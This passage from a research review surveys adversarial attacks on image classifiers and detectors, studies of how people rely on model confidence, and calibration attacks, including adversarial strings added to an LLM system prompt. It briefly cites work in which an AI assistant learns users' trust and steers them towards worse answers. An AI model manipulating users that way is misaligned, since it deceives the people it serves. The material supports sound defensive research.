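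The operator of an online service could make better use of the alerts by counting them for each account. Xu and colleagues suggest that detection could help identify malicious users, since attackers may fail many times before they succeed. Their software flagged 22% of failed attacks on CIFAR-10. At that rate, an attacker who submits 50 failed images sets off about 11 alerts, compared with two or three for an ordinary user who submits 50 clean images. But the 22% is a rough estimate because fewer than 30 attacks on CIFAR-10 failed.

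### Attackers who know about the detector

These calculations assume the hit rate stays at 85%, but an attacker who knows about the detector can look for images that fool the classifier without raising the score.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested feature squeezing against attackers with full access to the classifier and the detector. They took up to 100 digits and 100 CIFAR-10 images that the classifier had labelled correctly. For every one, they found an altered version that the classifier mislabelled and the detector did not flag.

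On CIFAR-10, these attacked images had an average score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the clean originals. A person who saw the scores would therefore have slightly less reason to suspect an attacked image than a clean one. The attackers had to make larger changes, with an average L2 distance of 0.601 instead of 0.214 without a defence. He et al. considered even larger changes to these images imperceptible but did not test this with people.

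Other detectors have failed in similar ways. Carlini and Wagner tested ten of them, though not feature squeezing, and evaded them all. The one most similar to feature squeezing blurs each image before classification. It corrected 80% of attacked digits when the attackers did not know about it. Attackers who did know could evade it with changes no larger than those needed to fool an unprotected classifier.

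The most resistant detector switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the predictions disagree. It caught 95% of attacks on CIFAR-10 that weren't designed to evade it, but attackers who designed for it succeeded 98% of the time. They needed changes about five times as large on CIFAR-10, but Carlini and Wagner still judged those changes invisible.

By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defence also tested it against attackers who knew about it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen such defences and weakened every one. Two of them compare the classifier's output on an image with its output after adding random noise, an idea close to feature squeezing. The attacks reduced the detection rate of one from a claimed 71.4% on CIFAR-10 to 0%. They also reduced the other's detection rate to 0%, and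 the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet.

Tramèr and colleagues give a convincing reason for these failures. Standard attacks tend to produce images on which the classifier is either unusually confident or unusually close to changing its label. A detector can learn to spot either pattern, but an attack can work without either. If attackers avoid both and the hit rate falls to zero, every alert a reviewer sees is false.

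### How far the replies go

Xu and colleagues replied in the 2018 version of their paper by repeating He and colleagues' test on digits with a different classifier and a much stricter threshold. Attackers who wanted any wrong label succeeded on 68% of images instead of all of them. When Xu and colleagues also capped the change to each pixel at 0.3, the success rate fell to 1%. They argue that without such a limit, attackers can succeed by producing images that people would find suspicious or unrecognisable.

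They also tried making the detector unpredictable by varying the threshold at which it rounds pixels to black or white. When attackers could change an image by any amount, this reduced their success rate from 68% to 17%. The rate rose to 46.5% when the attackers prepared for several possible thresholds, though many of the resulting images were even more distorted.

A detector makes a human reviewer more useful if it forces attackers to make visible changes, but the evidence that this happens is weak for colour photographs. It comes only from digits, where changes are easy to see. Carlini and Wagner found that defences that helped on digits often helped much less on CIFAR-10. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that stronger versions of existing attacks got past the combined detector with little visible distortion.

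A better argument for these detectors is that many attackers will not know about them or try to evade them. Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, trained detectors on clean and attacked medical scans. The attacks targeted the diagnostic model but not the detector. For attacks with an ε of 0.004, the best detector correctly classified 100% of CT scans and mammograms and 90.0% of brain MRI scans as clean or attacked.

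That ε is about one brightness step, a change that people in the bird survey almost always missed. Software can therefore catch some attacks that people usually miss, at least when the attacker doesn't try to evade it. Joel and colleagues found that their detectors did worse on even smaller changes, although those were also less likely to affect the diagnosis. Like the tests of feature squeezing, these accuracy figures are little help in estimating how many alerts would be right in a hospital where attacks are rare.

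### Using explanations to detect attacks

Some researchers have tried to detect attacks by checking whether a classifier relies on features that make sense to people. Ma and Ye (2025) consider this promising, but their paper, *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, mainly retests a 2018 method called AmI ("Attacks Meet Interpretability").

AmI identifies neurons in a face-recognition model that respond to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth, then strengthens their responses and weakens those of other neurons. It flags an image if the altered model identifies a different person than the original model does. Like feature squeezing, AmI compares two outputs for one received image, but it changes the model instead of the image.

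AmI strengthens a neuron's response v according to this formula:

v′ = 1.15v + (1 − exp(−(v − m) / (βσ)))v

Here m is the minimum response, σ is the standard deviation of the responses, and β controls the amount of strengthening. The default β of 60 multiplies a response five standard deviations above the minimum by about 1.23, and a β of 5 multiplies it by about 1.78.

The 2018 paper reported that AmI caught 97% and 98% of two kinds of attack that add a patch to the image. Ma and Ye found that it caught 19% and 40% with the default β. They could reproduce the published figures only by changing β to 8, and other attacks needed values from 12 to 19. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can't tune the detector this way.

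The 2018 test also included no clean images, so it could not measure false alarms. To see the effect of tuning, Ma and Ye ran AmI with a β of 5 on 6,705 images made with another attack. It flagged all 1,320 images that had fooled the face model, but also 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 that the model had still recognised correctly. These 4,948 are not false alarms on clean photographs, because the attack had altered them too. But a detector that flags so many correctly recognised faces would probably also flag most clean ones.

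With the default β, AmI flagged 10 of the 13 images that had fooled the model and only 10 of 4,251 others. Thirteen images are too few to give a reliable hit rate, although the result looks much better. The number of images that fool the face model should not depend on β, yet it differed greatly between the two runs, and Ma and Ye do not explain why. Their results also varied with the operating system and software framework, though they compared only a handful of images.

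The 2025 results are therefore no evidence that explanations have solved the problems of earlier detectors. Ma and Ye call for tests that measure both missed attacks and false alarms under varied conditions, much as Carlini and Wagner did eight years earlier.

### Showing the shift to a person

An interface in ordinary use could also apply feature squeezing and show the received image beside its simplified copy, with confidence bars under each. No published study appears to have tested how well operators detect attacks when shown this kind of confidence shift.

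Such a display might help with everyday photographs, because people can often see which of two labels is right. Suppose a photograph plainly shows a cat and the label changes from "dog" to "cat" after smoothing. The classifier's first answer was wrong, possibly because of an attack. If the label changes from "cat" to "dog", the smoothing has probably removed detail that the classifier needed, and the reviewer can dismiss the alert. The L1 score can be the same in both cases, so the reviewer would add information that the software lacks.

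However, the reviewer hardly needs the second panel to recognize an obvious cat. The direction of the change is much harder to interpret for a medical scan. If the model's diagnosis changes from "cancer" to "healthy" after smoothing, the smoothing may have removed either an attack or a faint sign of disease.

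## People shown a model's confidence: income predictions and deepfake videos

An operator who sees a confidence shift would have to decide how much weight to give it. Experiments that show people a simpler number, the model's confidence in one prediction, give some idea of how they make that decision. Most of these experiments measure how much people rely on a model that makes ordinary errors. In the deepfake experiments, participants do look for manipulation, but the model helping them has not been attacked.

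### Predicting incomes with a model's help

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to predict whether people in 1994 census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status. Each fact was shown with how many out of ten people with that characteristic earned over $50,000. These figures gave newcomers something like an expert's background knowledge.

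After 20 practice rounds, each participant judged 40 people. They first made their own prediction, then saw information from a model and chose between their own answer and the model's. They earned five cents for each correct final answer and lost two cents for each wrong one.

The participants were in eight groups of nine, which differed in three ways. Half of the groups saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten the model is correct on similar people. Half saw the model's prediction, while the others did not see it when choosing whether to let the model decide. Half had a model that did not use marital status, and they knew this.

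The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of model confidence between 50% and 100%. Participants therefore saw more cases the model was uncertain about than in a random sample, and the model's accuracy was 75%, compared with 84% on an ordinary test set. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues measured reliance by how often participants switched to the model's answer when it differed from their own, or let the model decide when they could not see its answer. Without the confidence score, people switched about equally often whether the model's confidence was high or low. Showing the score made them switch more often when confidence was above 80% but made little difference at lower levels. A designer would want this pattern, because the model's stated confidence closely matched how often it was right.

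The confidence score had the same effect when the prediction was hidden. These participants could not compare the prediction with the facts about the person, so they must have been relying on the score.

However, final answers were no more accurate with the confidence score than without it.

In a second experiment, nine more people saw an explanation instead of the score. It was a bar chart of how far each fact had pushed the prediction towards a higher or lower income. They switched about equally often whatever the model's confidence, much like people who had no extra information, and their final answers were no more accurate. They could have noticed that the model was unsure when the bars nearly cancelled out, but Zhang and colleagues suspect that they only checked whether the largest bar made sense. That bar was often marital status, which was a sensible reason whether or not the model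 was sure.

Nine people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, a 2020 experiment with about 300 participants, had a similar result on a different measure. Advice from a model slightly raised people's average confidence in their answers, but there was no evidence that adding explanations raised it further.

### Why accuracy stayed the same

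With only two possible answers, either the person or the model must be right whenever they disagree. If the person switches in a random share s of these cases, their final accuracy is

h + s(m − h)

where h is the person's accuracy alone and m is the model's. With h = 0.65 and m = 0.75, raising s from 0.4 to 0.6 adds two percentage points, which is less than one extra correct answer in 40. An experiment with 72 people could easily miss such a gain.

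A confidence score could help more if people could use it to decide when to keep their own answer. This requires cases in which people do better than the model, but in the income task they were less accurate on average at every level of model confidence. The cases that were hard for the model were also hard for them. On average, someone using only the confidence score to choose between their own answer and the model's could have done no better than by always accepting the model's.

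Suppose a model is 90% confident in 50 cases and 60% confident in another 50, and is right at those rates. It gets 75 right. A person who is right 70% of the time in both sets could follow the model in the first set and their own judgement in the second, getting 45 + 35 = 80 right. If the person's accuracy on the uncertain cases is only 55%, relying on the model in exactly the same cases gives 72.5, which is worse than the model alone.

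This kind of teamwork should work better for attacked photographs than for income predictions, because the person can often still see what the classifier got wrong. But the confidence score on an attacked photograph may be high exactly when the person should ignore it.

### Deepfake videos with a detector's probability

A deepfake is a video in which software has replaced or altered someone's face. In *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021) tested whether a detection model, which outputs the probability that a video is fake, helps people recognise deepfakes.

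The experiment had 9,492 participants. 304 came from the recruitment site Prolific, and the rest found the researchers' website on their own. They watched ten-second clips one at a time, knowing that half were fake, and rated each on a slider from certainly real to certainly fake. They then saw a model's estimate of the probability that the clip was fake, and could revise their answer. The model had won a competition with 2,116 entries.

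The main set had 50 clips. The recruited participants were right 66% of the time before seeing the model's probability and 73% afterwards. The model alone was right on 80% of these clips, but on only 65% of the full competition set of 4,000. According to the abstract, people with the model's help are more accurate than either alone. On these 50 clips, that is true of the whole crowd's averaged answers but not of the average recruited participant.

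Before they saw the model's probability, the recruited participants caught 57% of the fakes. Judging by the total share of "fake" answers, they also flagged about 19% of the real clips, for a d′ of roughly 1. With the model's help, the crowd's averaged answers caught more fakes at any given false-alarm rate, so the help did more than make people more likely to answer "fake".

Recruited participants grew more suspicious during the session, becoming 0.9% more likely to answer "fake" with each additional clip. By the end they were catching more fakes but also mislabeling more real clips as fake, and their overall accuracy had not changed.

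Every participant saw the model's probability, so no group revised its answers without it. A second look alone might have helped a little, but people spent a median of only three seconds revising, and whether they improved depended heavily on whether the model was right.

Groh and colleagues also ran a paired version in which 5,524 people saw each deepfake beside its original and had to pick the fake. For half of the 56 pairs, more than 83% of participants chose correctly. As with the paired X-rays, part of the advantage comes from knowing that one of the two videos is fake.

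### When the detector was wrong

Seeing the model's estimated probability that a clip was fake raised people's accuracy by an average of 10.4 percentage points on the 40 clips that the model judged correctly. On the ten that it got wrong or left undecided, accuracy fell by an average of 2.7 points. This loss was small partly because the model was undecided on some of those clips rather than wrong. Accuracy fell by 18 points on one very blurry deepfake, to which the model gave a 28% probability of being fake.

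Two deepfakes of political leaders, which were not part of the main set, show what a confident mistake can do.

| Deepfake | Model's probability that it is fake | People correct before | People correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Jong-un | 2% | 56% | 34% |
| Vladimir Putin | 8% | 70% | 55% |

Groh and colleagues suggest that participants may have asked themselves whether these leaders speak English or would say such things. Many still abandoned a correct answer after seeing the model's estimate. The researchers think the model failed because it had learned to recognise swapped faces, while these videos had altered lip movements. The videos were not designed to fool the model, but viewers would see the same misleading estimate if an attacker altered a video until the detector gave it a 2% probability of being fake.

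The average loss on the two leaders' videos was 18.5 points, compared with a gain of 10.4 points when the model was right. At those rates, the model's help would do more harm than good if the model were confidently wrong on more than about 36% of videos. Two videos are weak evidence for that figure, and even a high overall success rate would offer little protection against an attacker who needed only one particular video to go undetected.

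Viewers outside an experiment are also less alert. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) reports that people who were not looking for deepfakes were 51% accurate, compared with 66% in Groh and colleagues' experiment. The figures come from separate studies, so the warning may not explain the whole 15-point gap.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reuses Groh and colleagues' data to study independent aggregation, which combines the person's judgement with the model's instead of offering the model's as advice. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) tests another combination rule on the same experiment, using 1,347 judgements by 132 people. Combining independent judgements prevents a viewer from abandoning a correct answer, but a confident model error can still make the combined answer wrong. If a viewer gives a fake video a 70% chance of being fake and the model's estimate is 2%, the simple average is 36%,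 and the video is classified as real.

### Newer fakes and explained verdicts

The clips in Groh and colleagues' experiment date from a 2019–2020 competition. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people judged real and fake videos without help from a model. They caught 72% of the fakes and mistook 21% of the real videos for fakes, which gives a d′ of about 1.4. They felt equally confident about both, even though they were less accurate on the fakes.

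This is a problem for a display that lets people decide when to consult the model. Someone who confidently mistakes a fake video for a real one has no obvious reason to ask for help, or to change their answer if the model disagrees.

Detectors increasingly output written explanations with their verdicts. *XPlainVerse* (Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of one million real and manipulated images with such explanations, which developers can use to train and test detectors. Most explanations for the manipulated images describe visible flaws, such as inconsistent lighting or an implausible edge. Software discarded images in which the intended edit had failed or other parts of the image had changed too much.

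The human evaluation suggests that people can now barely tell fakes from genuine photographs by eye alone. Annotators called the remaining fakes "real" 44.9% of the time and "manipulated" 46.1% of the time, and answered similarly for genuine photographs.

Annotators also compared explanations, preferring the detailed machine-written ones in 61.8% of comparisons and the human-written ones in 30.0%. For technical users, they preferred the detailed version to a short one that gives a single reason (73.9% to 7.5%), but for general users they preferred the short one (46.5% to 38.3%).

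The evaluation also covered how realistic the images were, whether the edits were correct, and how readable and well grounded the explanations were. These ratings don't measure whether the explanations help people catch fakes.

The software that wrote the collection's explanations could compare each fake with the original photograph, and it also had the editing instruction and a list of differences. A detector in use would receive only the fake, so it would have to find the evidence itself and might produce an equally fluent explanation that points to the wrong thing. Even with the originals beside them, five annotators who described the same ten fakes only partly agreed, with agreement scores of 0.5 for what had changed and 0.44 for the visible evidence.

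### Trust after confidently wrong answers

People who discover that a confident answer was wrong may become more careful with the next one. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer and a confidence level supposedly from an AI system. For each one, they judged whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgement, and then learned whether they were correct.

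The AI was simulated, and the questions had fictional premises, so participants couldn't know or look up the answers and had to rely on the confidence score. In ordinary rounds, the AI's answer was right 70% of the time. Its stated confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. The researchers call these rounds calibrated, but the score was more useful than a calibrated one, because any answer with a confidence above 55% was always right. Someone who accepted every answer above 45% would judge correctly in about 91% of rounds. People who saw only ordinary rounds judged correctly in 89%, so they had learned to read the score almost perfectly.

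Another group saw ten ordinary rounds, then five wrong answers with confidences of 70% to 100%, then 45 more ordinary rounds. They bet five cents on average, compared with seven in the group that saw only ordinary rounds, and judged correctly 78% of the time. A third group saw five correct answers with low confidence in place of the wrong ones, and their bets also fell, but by less.

Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confidently wrong answers. The bets and judgements below come from the last 20 rounds, well after the errors had stopped.

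| Confidently wrong answers | Average late bet | Correct late judgements | Average earnings per round after the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8¢ | 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 6.4¢ | 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 82% | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | 5.3¢ | 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 86% | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | 5.8¢ | 84% | 2.9¢ |

A single error had no statistically significant effect on the size of bets. After five errors, people were again judging nearly as well as the group that had seen none, but they still bet less. More errors did not always mean lower bets or worse judgements.

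The researchers treat the bets as a measure of trust in the AI, but participants bet on their own judgement, which could be that the AI was wrong. Someone who thoroughly distrusted the AI could have bet ten cents against every answer. A lower bet therefore shows that a person had become less sure how to read the AI's confidence, which is slightly different from trusting the AI less.

The caution cost participants money because there were no further confident errors. They had no way of knowing this, and someone who suspects an attack would be sensible to expect more errors.

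When only the mathematics questions or only the trivia questions had confidently wrong answers, people bet less on both kinds, by 0.94 cents on the affected kind and 0.53 cents on the other. An attacker who can corrupt a model's answers on one kind of task might therefore also reduce its use on tasks the attacker cannot affect.

### Attacks timed to damage trust

Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making*, used actual adversarial examples to test whether an attacker can damage trust more by choosing when to attack. They asked 225 people to sort bird photographs into nine kinds. Participants gave their own answer, saw the label from a classifier that was 96% accurate on clean images, and then gave a final answer.

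Five of the first 16 photographs had been attacked. For some participants the researchers chose these five at random, and for others they chose photographs on which people tend to be confident. To identify such photographs, they had first asked 179 other people to label birds on their own. Each photograph's score was the share of people who gave its most common label, so a photograph that six of eight people labeled a gull scored 0.75. The researchers then trained a second network to predict whether a photograph would score high or low.

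All participants then judged the same ten unattacked photographs of middling difficulty, and the classifier labelled every one correctly. Those who had seen attacks on easy birds agreed with the classifier less often than those who had seen attacks on random ones (p = 0.031). They also reported trusting it less, though the evidence for that difference was weaker (p = 0.07). Timing explained only about 2% of the variation in agreement. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they switched to the classifier's label after disagreeing with it, the stricter measure of reliance.

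It made no clear difference whether the attack produced a random wrong label or the one the classifier rated least like the bird. Lu and colleagues suspect that labels a network treats as very different may not seem so different to people.

Every group saw five attacked photographs, so the experiment can compare kinds of attack but cannot measure how much trust people lose compared with seeing no attacks. Participants were also not asked to detect manipulation, and may have seen the wrong labels as ordinary mistakes.

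Displays that teach people about attacks often show a familiar object with an absurd label, the kind of error that lowered reliance more in this experiment. The classifier was right on all ten later photographs, so any reluctance to follow it could only reduce people's accuracy.

### Attackers who want to keep the user's trust

An attacker who wants to cause a wrong decision, rather than a loss of trust, has reason to avoid obvious early attacks, because the user may stop listening to the model before the decision that matters. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, argue that research on adversarial attacks should take account of this. They searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025 and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors such as trust or decision-making. They narrowed the list by keywords and text similarity before checking by hand,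 so they may have missed some.

They model a user's reliance as a running average:

new reliance = α × old reliance + (1 − α) × latest performance

The user follows the model while reliance is above a threshold. The simulation uses α = 0.8 and a threshold of 0.7. If reliance starts at 0.8, one complete failure lowers it to 0.64, and the user stops following the model. One perfect result then raises it to 0.71, just enough for the user to resume. The participants in the betting game recovered much more slowly.

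Fan and colleagues compare an attack on the first of several decisions with an attack on the last. They assume the early attack makes the user rely on their own judgement afterwards. Suppose there are ten decisions, the attack always works on a user who follows the model, the model is otherwise wrong 20% of the time, and the user alone is wrong 10% of the time.

| | Expected errors if the user is more accurate | Expected errors with the income task's accuracies |
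|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Attack on the first decision | 1.9 | 4.15 |
| Attack on the last decision | 2.8 | 3.25 |

In the left column, the user makes more errors when the attack comes at the end, but the attack itself causes only one wrong decision whenever it comes. The extra errors are the model's ordinary mistakes, which the user keeps accepting while they still trust it. An early attack leaves the user slightly better off than no attack, because it makes them lose trust in a model that is less accurate than they are.

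The right column uses the accuracies from the income experiment, 65% for the person and 75% for the model. The order reverses, and the early attack does more harm because it drives the user away from a model that is more accurate than they are. Advice to watch for late attacks would therefore suit only some teams.

Fan and colleagues argue that when an attacker can make two attacks, targeting the first and last decisions can work best because trust may recover in between. All these results come from calculations and simulations without human participants. *Learning to Lie* describes a related danger, in which the AI assistant itself is the attacker. The assistant answers trivia questions with three people, learns how their trust in it changes, and uses what it learns to steer the group towards worse answers.

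### When the attacker has chosen the confidence

The income experiment shows that people will follow an accurate confidence score. They would probably also follow an inaccurate one, since many of them followed the score without seeing the prediction behind it. Following the score is useful only when it is accurate, and an attacker can make it wrong for selected inputs while leaving it accurate for the rest.

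Suppose a model makes 10,000 predictions with 95% confidence on clean inputs, and 9,500 are right. An attacker adds ten inputs that the model gets wrong with the same confidence. Accuracy on high-confidence predictions falls only to 94.9%. Trusting them is still sensible overall, but a user couldn't detect the ten attacks from the model's accuracy. Practice with ordinary errors teaches the user to check low-confidence predictions, but the attacked ones have high confidence.

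The confidence score can still help against a careless attacker, because some attacks, such as the single-step attack in Xu and colleagues' tests, may leave the classifier's confidence low enough to make people check the prediction.

People may also learn about confident errors more slowly in practice than in these experiments. In the betting game, participants became cautious because they found out after every round whether the AI had been right. A moderator who approves a manipulated video may never find out that it was manipulated. Without that feedback, the moderator has no reason to trust the model less, and the attacker can use the same method again.

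## Attacks on the confidence score itself

An attacker can mislead a user by making small changes to an input that move the model's confidence score but leave its label the same. Suppose a user accepts any prediction with a confidence of at least 80% and checks the rest. The first two rows below use the cat photograph from the first section, and the third uses a photograph of a dog that the model already labelled "cat" before the attack. The attacked scores in the last two rows are invented.

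| Result of the attack | Paired display | Single-input display | User's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label with high confidence | "Cat" 84%, then "dog" 91% | "Dog" 91% | Accepts a wrong answer |
| Right label with lowered confidence | "Cat" 84%, then "cat" 45% | "Cat" 45% | Doubts a right answer |
| Existing wrong label with raised confidence | "Cat" 50%, then "cat" 97% | "Cat" 97% | Accepts a mistake they would have checked |

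*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) takes its name from attacks that change the confidence but keep the label, as in the last two rows. These attacks are easy to underrate in a paired display. A learner who looks mainly at the labels could conclude that the model had withstood the attack, and the raised score even looks like an improvement. AdvEx's accuracy bars would not change, because the model still gets the same images right.

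Lowering the confidence score on a correct answer can cause errors as well as unnecessary checks, because a user who knows less than the model, like most participants in the income task, may replace the right answer with a wrong one. Obadinma and colleagues also warn that an attacker could slow an organisation down by sending its reviewers many more cases.

### Measuring damage when accuracy stays the same

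One measure of this damage is the expected calibration error from the first section, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions with similar confidence. Another is the area under the risk-coverage curve, which depends only on the order of the confidence scores. To calculate it, software ranks the predictions from most to least confident, finds the error rate for the top one, the top two, and so on, then averages these rates. The average is low if the wrong answers have the lowest confidence.

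Take ten predictions, eight right and two wrong.

| | Confidence in right answers | Confidence in wrong answers | Calibration error | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before an attack | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 3% |
| After an attack that reverses the order | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 49% |
| After an attack that makes all scores equal | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 20% |

In the first row, the calibration error is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16. A user who checks everything below 0.5 finds both mistakes. After the order is reversed, the same user checks eight right answers and accepts the two wrong ones. With equal scores, the model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user find the mistakes. An attack can therefore lower the calibration error and still make the display less useful.

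### Attacks on image classifiers

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, attacked five classifiers on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Their attack lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones, without changing any predicted label.

With full access to the EfficientNetB0 classifier and an ε of 0.005, the attack left accuracy at 77.67% but raised the error rate, averaged over all confidence cutoffs, from 6.9% to 55.3%. Almost all of the 20% of predictions with the highest confidence were wrong. The classifier misclassifies only about 22% of the photographs, so roughly nine in ten of its mistakes must have moved into that top fifth.

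People would be very unlikely to see these changes. The attack used less than its full allowance on many photographs, and the average change was about 0.0026, which is smaller than one brightness step (about 0.004). However, an ordinary 8-bit image file stores only whole steps, so saving the picture would round the changes up or down. Galil and El-Yaniv do not report testing saved files.

The attack did less damage when the attacker had no access to the classifier's internals and designed it on ten other networks. EfficientNetB0's average error rate then rose to 18.5% with an ε of 0.005 and to 30.1% with an ε of 0.05.

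The attacker also has to know which answers are right. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that another accurate model could supply this information. Some attackers wouldn't need it. For example, one who wants to bankrupt a lender could raise the confidence of every prediction in favour of a loan.

Even SelectiveNet, a network that learns to reject uncertain inputs, was vulnerable. One version misclassified 0.67% of the CIFAR-10 images it accepted, and an attack with an ε of 0.005 raised this to 8.29%.

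Obadinma and colleagues measured calibration error directly. They attacked two kinds of classifier, ResNet-50 and the Vision Transformer (ViT), using 500 test images from each of three collections and an ε of 0.05. The table shows results for images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, under attacks that needed only the models' outputs.

| Attack | ResNet-50 average confidence | ResNet-50 calibration error | ViT average confidence | ViT calibration error |
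|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 0.052 | 88.2% | 0.064 |
| Lower every score | 46.5% | 0.540 | 40.4% | 0.572 |
| Raise every score | 99.6% | 0.124 | 97.4% | 0.043 |
| Lower right answers, raise wrong ones | 50.2% | 0.606 | 43.1% | 0.616 |

Accuracy stayed at 88.1% for ResNet-50 and 93.5% for ViT throughout. ViT had been underconfident, so raising every score brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy and reduced its calibration error. But the attack also aimed to raise the confidence of the model's mistakes, which would make them harder for a user to spot.

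Lowering confidence took less effort than raising it. For ViT predictions with a confidence of about 80%, the attacker needed an average of 9 queries to lower the score by ten points and 56 to raise it by ten. An attacker may therefore find it easier to overload reviewers with doubtful cases than to hide a mistake from them.

An ε of 0.05 is about 13 brightness steps. People in the bird survey caught over 80% of attacks at only 8 steps. Obadinma and colleagues found that smaller changes than 0.05 also worked, but they did not test whether people could see the smaller changes.

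Obadinma and colleagues tested three automatic detectors. One of them, SpectralDefense, analyses the frequencies in an image. On CIFAR-100, it was 98% accurate when the attack changed the label, but only 65.5% accurate when the attack lowered confidence and 50.5% when it raised confidence, which is about the same as guessing. All three detectors did much better on traffic signs when the attacker used the classifier's gradients, with accuracies of at least 85%. Saliency maps may not help people either, since the GradCAM examples in the paper barely changed under attack.

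### Confidence that a language model states in words

When chatbot users ask a language model how sure it is, it may write "80%" after its answer. This number is part of the generated text, unlike a classifier's softmax confidence, and it can change with the wording of the prompt.

In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) mainly tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, and ran fewer tests on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

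Obadinma and Zhu first used existing adversarial examples that target accuracy. The models' stated confidence fell by at most 5%, which they describe as general robustness. This is bad for users, because the attacked model is wrong more often but reports almost the same confidence as before.

The researchers then designed attacks to lower the stated confidence. One of them replaces, swaps or removes words in the question.

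| | Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which confidence fell | 42.5% | 37.9% |
| Average fall on those questions | 17.6 points | 11.1 points |
| Right answers that changed | 42.0% | 13.3% |

These attacks often change the answer as well as the confidence score, unlike the calibration attacks on images. Removing or swapping words can change a question's meaning, so some of the new answers may be reasonable replies to the altered question.

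The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, is a more realistic target than a user's question because it affects every user, and people have little reason to attack questions they type themselves. Adding a specially chosen string of words to the system prompt lowered Llama-3-8B's stated confidence by an average of 10.3 points, and by 29.5 points in the worst case. Random words lowered it by only 0.3 points.

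But random words changed 45.2% of the model's right answers, compared with 55.9% for the chosen string. Many of the answers therefore seem to have changed because the model is sensitive to any stray text. An operator who tested only the effect on confidence would miss this weakness.

Obadinma and Zhu report that common defences mostly failed or made things worse. They designed their attacks to lower confidence, so the results are little evidence of how easily someone could make a language model sound surer of a wrong answer. That kind of attack would probably mislead users more.

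### Training a model to be unsure under attack

If a classifier became less confident whenever someone altered its input, a confidence bar could serve as a warning. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, train classifiers to behave this way. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the model to give an attacked image its correct label with high confidence. Their method instead teaches it to spread its probability more evenly as the change gets larger:

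target = λ × (all probability on the correct label) + (1 − λ) × (equal probability for every label)

λ = (1 − d/ε)^ρ

Here d is the largest change to any pixel, up to the limit ε, and ρ controls how fast confidence should fall. With ten labels and ρ = 10, the target probability for the correct label is 100% on a clean image, about 41% when d is a tenth of ε, and almost exactly 10%, the same as for every other label, when d is half of ε.

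The software then rejects inputs with low confidence. Stutz and colleagues choose a threshold that rejects at most 1% of the clean images that the model classifies correctly. Attackers who know about the threshold will look for inputs that the model mislabels with high confidence, so the researchers tested the method against attacks that do this. They report that it resists unfamiliar kinds of attack better than ordinary adversarial training and loses less accuracy on clean images. These experimental results do not guarantee that a new attack will fail.

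The method could also make it easier for an attacker to lower the model's confidence in correct answers. It trains the model to give low confidence to altered images even when it could still identify the object. An attacker who only wants the software to reject good inputs might therefore need only a small change.

### Other defences against calibration attacks

Ordinary adversarial training gave EfficientNetB0 limited protection. With full access to the model and an ε of 0.0005, Galil and El-Yaniv's attack raised the average error rate to 14.5% with the training and 29.2% without it. With an ε of 0.005, the rate with the training was 57.0%, slightly worse than without it. Galil and El-Yaniv conclude that the training gives no significant protection, which is fair for the larger ε but too harsh for the smaller one.

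Obadinma and colleagues compared several defences against the attack that lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones. The results below are for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100.

| Defence | Accuracy | Calibration error before attack | Calibration error after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
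| Training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 |

Temperature scaling improved calibration on clean images but gave no protection against the attacks. Both kinds of training helped somewhat but reduced accuracy. Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues designed to defend against these attacks, did best. It moves all confidence scores into a narrow range near the top of the scale, on the assumption that a good classifier is usually right.

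However, a lower calibration error may not help the user much here. Compression scaling largely keeps the order of the scores, so if the attack has put wrong answers above right ones, most will stay above them. And if every score is high, a user who checks only predictions below 80% may not check any.

### Limits that no attack can exceed

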